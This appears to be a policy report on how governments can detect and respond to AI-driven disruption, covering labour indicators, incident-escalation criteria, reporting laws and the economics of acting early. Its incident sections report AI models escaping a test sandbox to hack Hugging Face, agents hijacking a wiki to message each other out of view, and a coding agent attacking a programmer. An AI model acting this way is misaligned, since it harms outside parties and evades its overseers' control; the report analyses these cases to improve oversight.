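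Payroll data are detailed and available quickly, but they belong to a private company, ADP. Outside researchers cannot inspect its records, although the Stanford lab publishes monthly results for each occupation. A government that tied a policy to these figures would depend on ADP's continued cooperation and on a sample that changes as firms switch payroll providers.

European officials face similar gaps. In June 2026, the European Policy Centre and the Open Markets Institute brought economists, civil servants and campaigners together in Brussels to rank possible indicators. Goodger and Wierzbicka list the four that participants put first:

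- job vacancies at junior level
- AI exposure and adoption in each occupation
- changes in the structure of firms that AI has caused
- labour's share of gross domestic product

The list combines early signals with a late one, and it leaves out unemployment. The third item could be valuable because a firm that uses AI to replace junior staff will see its mix of junior and senior staff change before its total headcount falls. A consultancy, for example, might go from five juniors per manager to two. But using this indicator requires already being able to tell which changes AI caused. The participants acknowledged that the indicators differ greatly in how reliable their sources are and how confidently anyone can attribute them to AI. The ranking reflects the participants' judgment, and nobody has tested how well the four indicators would predict disruption.

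Goodger and Wierzbicka propose a permanent unit in the European Commission's employment directorate, modelled on Britain's AI Economics Institute, that would publish live dashboards. They also want the law to require AI companies to give researchers access to usage data. They argue that these companies benefit when employers assume AI is inevitable, and have less to gain from revealing how much their customers actually use it. AI companies hold the usage records, while payroll companies and governments hold payroll and tax records. If researchers could link the two for the same firms, they could check whether employers cut junior hiring after they began handing work to AI.

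## Incidents and slow-building harms as warning signs

Governments rely heavily on reports of individual incidents to spot threats to security and public life, such as a cyberattack or a chatbot that feeds a user's delusions. Labour statistics can show that employers are hiring fewer young people, but they don't help spot these threats. An incident can influence policy only after someone observes it, it meets a definition of what counts as an incident, someone reports it to the authorities, and an official judges it severe enough to need a response.

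In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, recount that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and that OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face could see the damage, but OpenAI held the records that explained it. The public knows about the breach because both companies chose to disclose it. An emergency-services official in California, where OpenAI is based, told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for mandatory reporting to the state, according to Mission Local.

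Other incidents are missed at other steps. Some state-run influence campaigns left no trace in any AI developer's systems. Gomez and Machado note in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response* that only intelligence agencies and journalists found them. Definitions can also stay unsettled for years. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that the United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022 but still has no settled definition of a reportable incident. At the third step, the developer is often the only party that knows about a danger and has the least to gain from reporting it. A harm spread thinly over millions of people may never produce a case that an official would call severe.

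A low number of reported incidents can therefore mean that little is going wrong or that the reporting system is missing most of it.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed a procedure for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response, then tried it on ten documented cases. By "escalate" they mean asking governments to coordinate across borders. A weaker outcome, "alert", leads to shared information or practical help, and "discard" means that no international response is needed. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

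1. **Causation.** AI was a cause of the incident. The assessor records how confident this judgment is.
2. **Scope.** No existing legal exclusion applies, such as one for military use.
3. **Immediate escalation.** The incident involves help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned), or a developer's loss of control. Such cases escalate at once, even if nobody has yet been hurt.
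4. **Pattern.** If the incident shares a root cause with other recent ones, the assessor judges them as a group.
5. **Harm.** The harm fits a recognised category and reaches level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic) on a five-level scale.
6. **Spread.** Containing the incident requires several countries to work together.
7. **Irreversibility.** Permanent damage in one country has effects in others.
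8. **Near miss.** A narrowly avoided incident has exposed a weakness that other developers or countries share.

Five of the ten cases escalated, two produced alerts and three ended in discard.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Escalate | Cyber-espionage by a state-backed group using Anthropic's Claude Code; sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok; psychological harm from chatbots; Russian influence campaigns; disinformation planted in AI training data |
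| Alert | An exposed database at a platform for AI agents; a coding agent that publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work |
| Discard | An alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed; military targeting systems; a company's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The exposed database of Moltbook, the platform for AI agents, is an example of a discrete incident. Security researchers got into it in under three minutes and obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The case passed the causation and scope criteria, but Gomez and colleagues rated the actual harm at level 2 or 3, which is too low for immediate escalation. A malicious intruder could have caused harm at level 4 or 5, so the case triggered an alert under the near-miss criterion, whereas a rule that counted only actual harm would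 have discarded it.

The Grok deepfakes were a cumulative harm. Thousands of users acting independently made sexualised images of people without their consent, including images of children, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate level 2 or 3 and would not trigger immediate escalation. But the images had a common root cause, so criterion 4 allowed them to be assessed together by the researchers, who rated the group level 4 or 5 and escalated it.

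Gomez and colleagues also report that, under the scale's numerical descriptions, the deepfakes did not reach level 4 in any category of harm. They reached level 3 in several categories, but the procedure has no way of adding these up. The same was true of the psychological harm from chatbots. By the written rules, neither case should have passed the severity test, so the results seem to depend on the researchers' judgment that the scale had underrated both harms. An official applying the criteria literally might have discarded both cases.

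The causation criterion can also rule out a case too early. In the ricin plot, nobody had confirmed whether AI was involved, and an investigation might have been the only way to find out. A government that investigates only after AI's role is established will tend to miss cases where that role is hard to see.

Ten cases are enough to expose flaws in the criteria, but too few to estimate how often the criteria fail. The people who designed the criteria also applied them, and other assessors might have decided differently. All ten cases were prominent enough to attract attention, so they provide little evidence about false alarms. Measuring those would require running a few hundred ordinary software faults and complaints through the same criteria and counting how many escalate.

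### Four designs that hide incidents

Gomez and colleagues compared their criteria with the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, and found four designs that lead to missed warning signs.

Waiting for confirmed harm can be a mistake when the danger is visible earlier. If thieves copy a model's weights, the developer may notice the theft but cannot see what they do next. By the time someone connects a later attack to the stolen model, it may be too late to intervene. Public health has a stricter rule for such situations. The World Health Organization's regulations require a country to report even a single case of smallpox immediately. Gomez and colleagues would reserve this kind of immediate reporting for dangers that leave little time to act, are likely to cause severe and irreversible harm, and unfold where no single party can see both the cause and the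 result.

Another mistake is to assess every incident separately, which would have hidden the deepfake problem. In the EU, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires banks to add together IT incidents that have the same root cause, so a series of small failures can count as a major incident.

Thresholds can also be impossible to test. The AI Act counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as a serious incident. To apply this, a developer would need to identify every relevant obligation, decide what would infringe each one, and work out how an infringement would appear in its own data. A numerical threshold is easier to check but may be set too high to be useful. DORA uses several moderate ones, including 100,000 affected clients and 24 hours of disruption.

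The fourth design treats every harm as an event, so it fails for harms that continue at a low level with no identifiable start. Those harms need a different kind of monitoring.

### What the law counts as an incident

The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of obligations to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. According to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), separate articles require reporting for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models.

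SB 53 defines four categories of "critical safety incident". The best-known threshold, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage, applies to only one of them. Stolen weights and loss of control count if they lead to death or bodily injury, so one injured person could be enough. The fourth category, which requires no harm, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena note that New York and Illinois define the term identically.

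The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a proposed federal law, keeps the same four categories but drops the injury requirement from two of them, so three of the four now apply even if no harm has occurred.

| | EU AI Act | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | Only if a listed harm follows | Only if someone dies or is injured | Yes |
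| Loss of control | Only if a listed harm follows | Only if someone dies or is injured | Yes |
| Model deceives its developer | Only if a listed harm follows | Yes, with conditions | Yes, with the same conditions |
| One death caused by AI | Yes | Only with stolen weights or loss of control | Not by itself |
| Usual deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |

The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers more dangers that have not yet hurt anyone than the AI Act does, but less ordinary harm. If a chatbot contributed to one person's death, the AI Act could require a report, while the FRONTIER Act would require one only if the case also involved something like a loss of control. The bill also covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Officials could raise that threshold but not lower it, so a dangerous model trained more efficiently could stay outside the law.

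These details may change. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page showed the bill in committee in early September 2026, and Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026) reports that a cosponsor wanted to add explicit rules on containing models.

### Would these rules have caught the test breakouts?

Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts similar to OpenAI's within days, and none of them triggered California's law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Nobody had been injured, so only the law's deception category could have applied. Arnold and Llerena considered whether that category covered the Hugging Face breach and found it doubtful, for every condition, that the breach met it.

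The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts did not establish whether they had tried to hide it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the breach as exempt because it began in a safety evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exemption more narrowly, arguing that the evaluation was designed to measure hacking skill in a controlled setting, not to produce an attack on a real company. Their reading seems closer to the law's text, which exempts only tests "designed to elicit" the deceptive behaviour. The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher risk of catastrophe, because the breach caused limited financial damage and came nowhere near causing mass casualties.

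Their main objection is that a company only has to file a report after it has determined what the model was doing and how dangerous it was, even though reports are meant to help outsiders answer those questions.

The European rules might also have missed the breach, because it is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face disrupted critical infrastructure or seriously harmed property. Küsters adds in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. OpenAI has filed a European report on a separate case from the spring, in which its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to send one another messages. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Commission confirmed the filing but would not say when it arrived. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported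 the case promptly, as the rules require.

By contrast, the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, classed the Hugging Face breach as an AI incident. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) gives the automatically generated explanation that a malfunctioning AI system had directly led to a cyberattack. The monitor only catalogues events, so its broad definition places no burden on companies.

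The FRONTIER Act would probably have required a report, because models that leave a closed test and attack another company appear to be out of control. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and OpenAI could argue that it kept control because it could have shut the models down at any time. A developer might also accidentally leave a test connected to the internet, so that a model told to attack a simulated company attacks a real one. Because the model followed its instructions, it is unclear whether the developer lost control or only made a mistake.

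Two other features of the bill would have helped. The 72 hours begin when a developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so the developer could not delay reporting until its investigation was complete. Members of the public could also submit reports, so Hugging Face could have alerted the government before OpenAI identified its own models.

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, other members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026) notes that the bill generally excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not cover the breach that helped prompt it.

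Some exemption is reasonable because developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour to learn about it, and they might test less if every bad result required an urgent report. But this argument is much weaker once a test affects someone outside it. A law could exempt whatever happens inside the test environment and require a report as soon as a model reaches an outside system without permission. Such a law would have covered the Hugging Face breach without anyone having to decide whether the models were deceptive.

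A wider definition of an incident also produces more reports of little importance. Arnold and Llerena would accept this where reporting takes little effort, and reserve narrow definitions for rules that require detailed reports. For less urgent cases, they suggest periodic reports that companies could combine and anonymise.

The breach influenced policy even though it met no state's definition. Representative Erin Houchin cited it in support of the FRONTIER Act when the sponsors announced the bill, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. Publicity brought the breach to policymakers' attention, which the reporting system was meant to do, but publicity favours dramatic incidents that companies are willing to disclose. KQED notes that other developers may have had similar failures without disclosing them.

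### Harms with no start or end

Some harms occur continuously rather than as separate incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for conditions such as psychosis or mania. They also cite an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, which found that fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to undermine users' judgment. That share rose between late 2024 and late 2025.

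It is difficult to know how much of this harm AI causes. In any group of several hundred million people, some will be seriously ill in a given week whether or not they use a chatbot, so the 500,000 figure is not a count of people whom ChatGPT has harmed. A trigger based only on the presence of such users would be useless, because it would fire every week. But if officials ignored the figure for that reason, they could miss a real deterioration.

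Gomez and colleagues propose tolerance-based monitoring, which they borrow from finance. Banks expect to lose some money to fraud and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. For AI, an abnormal change in the rate, severity or distribution of a harm would trigger escalation.

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and over the past six months an average of 70 in every 100,000 have shown signs of a crisis. That is 70,000 people a week. The regulator requires a report if the rate is more than 7 above this baseline in any week, or more than 3 above it for four weeks in a row. After the company releases a new model, the weekly rates are

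71, 74, 75, 74, 75.

No week exceeds 77, so the first rule does not fire. The second fires in the fifth week, after four consecutive weeks above 73. The rate averaged 4.5 above the baseline during those four weeks, or about 4,500 additional people a week. A system that looked for individual incidents might have found nothing, because every conversation could have been ordinary.

The trigger would start an investigation into what caused the rise. The new model may be reinforcing delusions, but the company may also have improved its detection software or attracted more vulnerable users. Investigators could check whether the same rise occurred among users who still have the old model.

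The choice of baseline matters as much as the tolerance. If the regulator always compares the rate with its average over the previous six months, it can miss a slow rise. A rate that climbs by 0.5 a month would usually be only about 1.5 above that average, well within the tolerance, but after two years it would have risen from 70 to 82, adding 12,000 people a week. With a fixed baseline of 70, the trigger would fire in the seventh or eighth month. A fixed baseline, however, treats the original 70,000 as normal, even though nobody has established that this level is acceptable.

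A rate also doesn't show growth in the number of users. If the service grew from 100 million to 150 million people and the rate stayed at 70 per 100,000, the number in crisis would rise from 70,000 to 105,000 a week without activating the trigger. A health service would need both the rate and the number, because its workload depends on how many people are in crisis.

No AI regulation yet uses this kind of trigger. Gomez and colleagues think companies must first adopt common definitions, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's categories overlap but don't match, and measure continuously instead of publishing occasional studies. Until then, each company in effect chooses its own baseline. A company could lower its reported rate by changing what it counts, so outside auditors would need access to the method as well as the results.

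### A cluster of outages with an unclear cause

A cluster of incidents can look like a sign of AI disruption before anyone has evidence that AI caused the incidents. For example, large outages could hit a bank, a hospital network, a phone company, an airport and a tax office in the same week, and many people could suspect AI even though investigators find no evidence that the outages are connected or that a cyberattack caused them.

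Chance can produce clusters like this one. If large outages were unrelated and happened once a week on average, five or more would fall in the same week about once every five years. The true average may be different, and without a consistent record of outages, a government cannot tell how unusual such a week is.

AI could still be indirectly linked to one of the outages. For example, an AI tool might have found a security flaw in the tax office's software, and staff might have broken the system while rushing to fix the flaw before attackers could exploit it. AI would then have contributed to the outage without malfunctioning or carrying out an attack.

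The causation criterion used by Gomez and colleagues works badly for these five outages. An assessor who counted only malfunctions or attacks by an AI system would exclude all five. Counting every effect of AI-discovered flaws would include the tax office's outage, and might tempt the assessor to group the other four with it although nobody had shown that they had the same cause.

The remedy also depends on which account is right. Better testing of updates and more staff to install them might prevent an outage caused by a hurried update, but tighter controls on AI agents would not. A government could find out whether rushed fixes are a growing problem by recording the cause of every large outage, including whether it followed an emergency fix for a flaw that AI had found. A sustained rise in such outages would be evidence of disruption from AI even if no AI system had failed.

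## How much evidence is enough: the costs of acting early and late

Labour statistics and incident reports will rarely prove that AI is causing severe disruption until much of the damage has happened. A government that wants to act sooner has to decide how probable the disruption must be to justify protective measures. That threshold depends on how much harm would result from acting too early or too late, and on how much the government would learn by waiting.

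### A simple rule for acting now or waiting

Suppose a government is considering a costly policy, such as mandatory testing of frontier models. Four quantities matter:

- *p* is the chance of severe disruption.
- *L* is the loss that the policy would prevent if the government adopted it now and the disruption came.
- *C* is the cost of the policy.
- *f* is the share of the protection that the government loses by waiting until it knows the truth.

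If the government acts now, it pays *C* whatever happens. If it waits and the danger turns out to be unreal, it pays nothing. If the danger is real, it pays *C* later and also suffers the loss *fL*, because the policy came late. The expected cost of waiting is therefore *p*(*C* + *fL*), and acting now is better when

*p* > *C*/(*C* + *fL*).

Suppose *C* is $10 billion and *L* is $200 billion. The bar is 10/110, or about 9%, if waiting would lose half of the protection, and 10/30, or about 33%, if waiting would lose only a tenth.

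Two ministers could agree that the chance of disruption is 20% and still disagree about what to do, because one thinks a late policy would work nearly as well as an early one. An ordinary cost-benefit test would not reveal their disagreement. At 20%, acting now prevents an expected loss of 40 for a cost of 10, so it passes easily. But if *f* is 0.1, waiting has an expected cost of 6, which is 4 less than the cost of acting now. That difference is the option value of waiting.

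Research on *f* may therefore be more useful than another forecast. The economists discussed earlier gave rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14% chance. Rapid progress is not the same as severe disruption, but a government that used 14% for *p* would act now if *f* were 0.5 and wait if *f* were 0.1.

### What moves the bar

The rule assumes that a government that waits will learn the whole truth and then act on it, and that the policy will cost the same later as now. It also treats a loss of 200 as ten times as bad as a loss of 20. A country might never recover from the largest losses, so when these are possible, its government should act on weaker evidence than the rule requires.

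The formula also holds only if a late policy would be worth adopting. With these numbers, it would not be when *f* exceeds 0.95. The choice is then between acting now and never acting, and the bar for acting now is *C*/*L*, or 5%.

Early rules can be hard to repeal. Even if the danger proves unreal, the officials who run a rule and the companies that have adapted to it may defend it, so that it goes on costing money. If *W* is the total waste from an unnecessary policy, the bar for acting becomes *W*/(*W* + *fL*).

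| Waste if the danger is unreal (*W*) | Bar if *f* = 0.1 | Bar if *f* = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2: repeal recovers most of the cost | 9% | 2% |
| 10: the original assumption | 33% | 9% |
| 30: the rule outlives its purpose | 60% | 23% |

An expiry date can therefore justify a policy on much weaker evidence, provided that legislators really let it expire.

The government may also learn very little by waiting. Suppose it has only a chance *q* of learning the truth in time, and would otherwise adopt the policy later based on its present odds. Then *qC* replaces *C* in the original formula. If *q* is 0.2 and *f* is 0.1, the bar for acting now drops from 33% to 9%. If a government expects to be just as uncertain in two years, it would lose some protection by waiting, with no benefit in return.

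Nobody has reliable values of *L* or *f* for any major AI policy, so the rule cannot settle whether to adopt one. But applying it requires people on each side to state what they believe about delay, repeal and learning.

### The arithmetic of delay

How much protection a government loses depends partly on how fast the harm grows before the policy takes effect. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, warns that legislation might take 24 months after a danger sign appears. If a harm doubles every nine months, then during two years of legislating it grows by a factor of

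2^(24/9) ≈ 6.3.

The response lag also includes the time officials need to notice the harm and attribute it to AI. If that takes another nine months, the harm grows nearly 13-fold. A government that could tolerate at most 100,000 victims a year would then have to start responding at about 8,000 a year. If legislators had passed the law beforehand and officials needed only six months to bring it into force, the harm would grow about 3.2-fold, and the government could start responding at roughly 31,000 a year.

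*f* can be small even when harm grows fast. Suppose the harm doubles every nine months for four years and then stops. A policy that ended it after two years would still prevent 86% of the four-year total, because most of the harm would have come later. *f* would then be 0.14, and the bar would be 27% with the original costs. But if the policy could only hold the harm at its level when the policy began, a two-year delay would lose 38% of the protection, and the bar would be 12%.

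Shutting down a service that criminals use for fraud might end the harm, but limiting new uses of AI at work might only stop the harm from growing, since firms would already have reorganised around the tools they have. No harm doubles forever, so a government that extrapolates from a few early measurements may badly overestimate how urgent the problem is.

### Where the theory of option value came from

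Economists first studied this kind of choice in work on land and pollution. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry, in the same year, developed the theory behind option value. The OECD uses their term, "quasi-option value", and notes that this value exists only if the future is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is a chance to learn.

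Consider a plan to flood a valley for a reservoir. Building now brings in 10 during the first period. In the second period, there is a 60% chance that the reservoir is worth 50 and a 40% chance that the valley turns out to have been precious, for a net loss of 60. The second period is worth 0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 60 = 6 on average, so building now is worth 10 + 6 = 16.

If the planners wait and learn which case is true, they will build only in the good case. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 50 = 30, which is 14 more than building now. Planners who ignored the chance to learn would value waiting at only 6, and the 24 they overlooked is the quasi-option value.

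Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, stress that irreversibility alone does not make waiting the better choice. If building now brought in 30 in the first period, it would be worth 36 in total, and the planners should build even though they could learn more by waiting.

Both the spread of AI and policies to restrict it can be hard to undo. Pindyck (2001) analyzed a similar conflict in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*. Irreversible pollution is a reason to act early, while money that a government can't recover is a reason to wait.

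In Pindyck's example, a policy to end certain emissions costs $2 billion and passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $0.5 billion. Waiting ten years is still better by $87 million, because there is an even chance that the damage will prove too small to justify the policy. Acting now is better by $162 million if the pollution disappears half as quickly, or by $98 million if the government can instead recover 90% of the cost by reversing the policy.

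More uncertainty can strengthen the case for waiting. When Pindyck widened the range of possible damage but kept the average the same, the advantage of waiting rose from $87 million to $506 million. The favourable outcome now involved less damage, so an unnecessary policy would have been a greater waste. This result depends on the government still being able to act usefully ten years later, which it might not be if anyone can download a dangerous AI model.

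Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often affect the timing of environmental policy more than irreversible damage does. This is a serious concern for people who want early AI rules, and it strengthens the case for making them easy to reverse.

### Two models of AI and their opposite advice

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply option value to the spread of AI. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch to a new technology that makes output grow faster. The technology may also cause a disaster, after which some sectors can't switch back. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster will come, but each year without one makes it less likely.

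In their example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. By their formula, 20 years without a disaster would reduce the chance to about 8%. A disaster would cost each affected sector between one and five times its output, and half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it. The best course is to adopt the technology first in sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and expand as confidence grows. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year.

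If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In the model, a more capable technology is adopted more slowly because it also does more damage in a disaster. Faster growth also makes a short delay less harmful, because most of the benefits lie far in the future. In sectors where the damage would be small, a more capable technology is adopted faster.

The 60-year figure is sensitive to the choice of discount rate. The example discounts the future at 4% a year, barely above the 3.8% growth rate, and Acemoglu and Lensman prove that adoption falls towards zero as the two rates converge. They call the paper a first attempt and ask readers to interpret it with caution. Their argument for regulation is stronger than their estimates of timing. Firms adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage they might cause. A government could correct this with taxes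 that differ by sector, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) objects to this model's assumption that people learn about the danger as time passes, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Gans calls this "lab learning" and considers what happens if harms appear only when people use AI in the real world.

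Suppose a year of AI use brings a benefit of 1 if AI is safe and a net loss of 2 if it is harmful, and the chance of harm is 40%. A government that could not learn which is true would reject AI, because using it would lose 0.2 a year on average. But suppose one year of full use reveals whether AI is harmful, and the government can then withdraw it. The expected loss in the first year is still 0.2, but there is a 60% chance of gaining 1 in the second. Even if the government values a gain of 1 next year at only 0.9 today, the trial is worth 0.54 − 0.2 = 0.34. Gans would have such a government adopt AI in order to learn.

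The advice changes again if adoption is irreversible. The table compares the best initial speed of adoption with the best initial speed if the government could learn nothing. An "optimist" is a government that would adopt AI based on its current beliefs, and a "pessimist" is one that would refuse.

| How the government learns | If it can reverse adoption | If it cannot reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
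| From real use | Faster | Slower for an optimist, sometimes faster for a pessimist |
| From tests or the passage of time | No change | Slower for an optimist, no change for a pessimist |

Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction decades earlier. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether a field contains oil, but biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants without felling it. Fisher and Hanemann add that the amount of development matters, because the company may learn nearly as much from a few exploratory wells as from a full oilfield.

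AI harms fall into both groups. Researchers can test a model in a laboratory before its release to see whether it would help someone design a pathogen. But laboratory tests cannot show how graduate careers will change when thousands of employers adopt AI at once. Early use may reveal those effects, but by then firms may have cut the training posts that a government would want to restore.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, propose a middle course. A regulator would first decide whether a developer may release a system to everyone or must try it on a limited group. After a trial, the regulator would approve a wider release or order the developer to withdraw the system. In their model this works better than a tax on expected harm, because developers may be more optimistic than the regulator, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs.

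They cite Project Glasswing as a restricted release of this kind, in which Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos model to selected organisations in April 2026. The method suits harms that appear among the first few thousand users. It would reveal much less about unemployment or political polarisation, which may appear only when a large part of the population uses a system. A developer also cannot withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

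### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In 2024, Rishi Bommasani and other AI researchers called for AI policy to rest on scientific evidence. They proposed a "blueprint", quoted in Transformer, that would match conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to candidate policy responses. Under this approach, a law would impose few burdens on companies unless the relevant evidence appeared.

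Transformer supports evidence-based policy but warns that some people use the phrase "evidence-based" to put off all regulation. For the worst dangers, conclusive evidence would come only from the catastrophe itself. Bommasani's group avoids this problem by counting AI capabilities as evidence, so its proposal does not require anyone to be hurt before policymakers act.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks. They compare today's rhetoric about AI with the debates over tobacco in about 1965 and fossil fuels in about 1985, when calls for more evidence helped industries delay regulation.

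The comparison is a good warning about motives but weaker evidence about AI. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence, whereas the evidence for some of the most serious AI risks is still limited. The examples are also selective because both dangers proved real, and a fair test of early warnings would include warnings about dangers that didn't materialize.

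Casper and colleagues' main recommendation, that AI regulation should first aim to help people identify, study and debate the risks, is easier to accept. They discuss 15 regulatory goals that serve this aim and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do substantially more. Rules that produce evidence usually cost less than restrictions on what companies may build, and they raise the chance that the government will learn something while it waits. Such rules can be worthwhile even for an official who thinks severe disruption is unlikely.

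Requiring evidence also gives power to whoever can supply it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of public comments on proposed American AI rules, discusses the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions by submitting large volumes of complex information. It distinguishes "issue advocates", who cite evidence that narrows the choice towards the policy they favour, from "honest brokers", who bring in diverse views and widen the options. AI companies hold most of the data on how people use their models, so a regulator that must prove harm before it can demand those data may never be able to prove it.

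A lack of evidence can still be informative, depending on how likely the harm was to show itself. Gans's model includes a way to calculate this. Suppose the chance of a serious harm is 20%, and that if the harm were real, officials would have had an 80% chance of seeing signs of it by now. If they have seen none, the chance falls to

(0.2 × 0.2)/(0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%.

If officials would have had only a 10% chance of noticing harm, the same lack of evidence lowers the probability of harm only to about 18%. If the threshold for acting is 9%, the first government should wait and the second should act. A lack of evidence is therefore a strong argument for waiting when monitoring is good, but a very weak one when nobody has looked.

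The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves governments to resolve the "evidence dilemma" it describes. The right balance between acting early and waiting for more evidence will differ from one danger to another, so a single standard of proof for all AI policy would be too strict for some dangers and too lax for others.

### Could governments lose the ability to act?

The case for waiting assumes that governments can still act later. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines how they could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that such systems could cause human extinction.

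The paper considers an international agreement that would ban the largest training runs, gather AI chips into monitored data centres and restrict some research. Barnett lists 15 developments that would make such an agreement harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Reversibility | Number | Examples |
|---|---:|---|
| Almost impossible | 5 | A developer trains or releases a catastrophically dangerous model; researchers find more efficient ways to train models |
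| Difficult | 6 | Chips spread to places where nobody tracks them; society comes to depend on AI |
| Reversible | 4 | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse international inspections |

The training of AI models is easier to control than their use. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The weights of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy has been deleted.

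More efficient training would gradually undermine the agreement too. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips now. If training takes the same time, ten chips would be enough after a little over eight years at the slow rate, or just over two at the fast rate.

Barnett thinks nobody will be able to recognise the point of no return beforehand, and so recommends acting early, with measures well short of a halt. Governments would track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, develop ways to monitor what chips are doing, require companies to report capabilities, and begin talks between the United States and China.

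Under the decision rule, such preparations can be worthwhile even when a restriction is not. Suppose the chance of disruption is 5%, *f* is 0.5, and *C* and *L* are still 10 and 200. The bar is 9%, so the government should not adopt the restriction yet. Waiting has an expected cost of 0.05 × 110 = 5.5. If preparations would let the government respond faster and reduce *f* to 0.1, the expected cost of waiting would fall to 0.05 × 30 = 1.5. Those preparations are therefore worth up to 4 to the government.

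Barnett describes the costs as relatively small but does not estimate them, and some could be considerable. Steering buyers away from owning chips and towards large cloud companies would strengthen those companies, and chips that must always report their location could trouble owners who worry about surveillance. The argument that a point of no return may be invisible can also justify acting at any time, however weak the evidence. It is most convincing for measures that would be easy to abandon, and for the losses that Barnett rates as almost impossible to reverse.

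### The price of premature rules

Sarma and colleagues describe easily overlooked drawbacks of acting early. Money spent on a speculative danger cannot be spent on present problems. Rules can favour large companies over start-ups, discourage developers from publishing models openly, and block defensive uses of AI, such as finding security flaws before attackers do.

Compliance costs give established companies an advantage when smaller competitors must pay the same amount. A $5 million annual audit would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with $5 billion in annual revenue, but half at one with $10 million. Exempting small developers reduces this problem, but it leaves a gap if a small developer can build a dangerous model. Established companies may later defend a rule that keeps competitors out, which makes the rule harder to repeal.

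The largest cost of acting early may be lost benefits, such as a medical tool that nobody builds. Sarma and colleagues point out that officials tend to give too little weight to innovations nobody pursued, because no one can count them. Researchers can occasionally measure part of the effect. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability law would be extended. The drop does not necessarily mean that patients were worse off, but it suggests that even the prospect of a rule can change what companies attempt.

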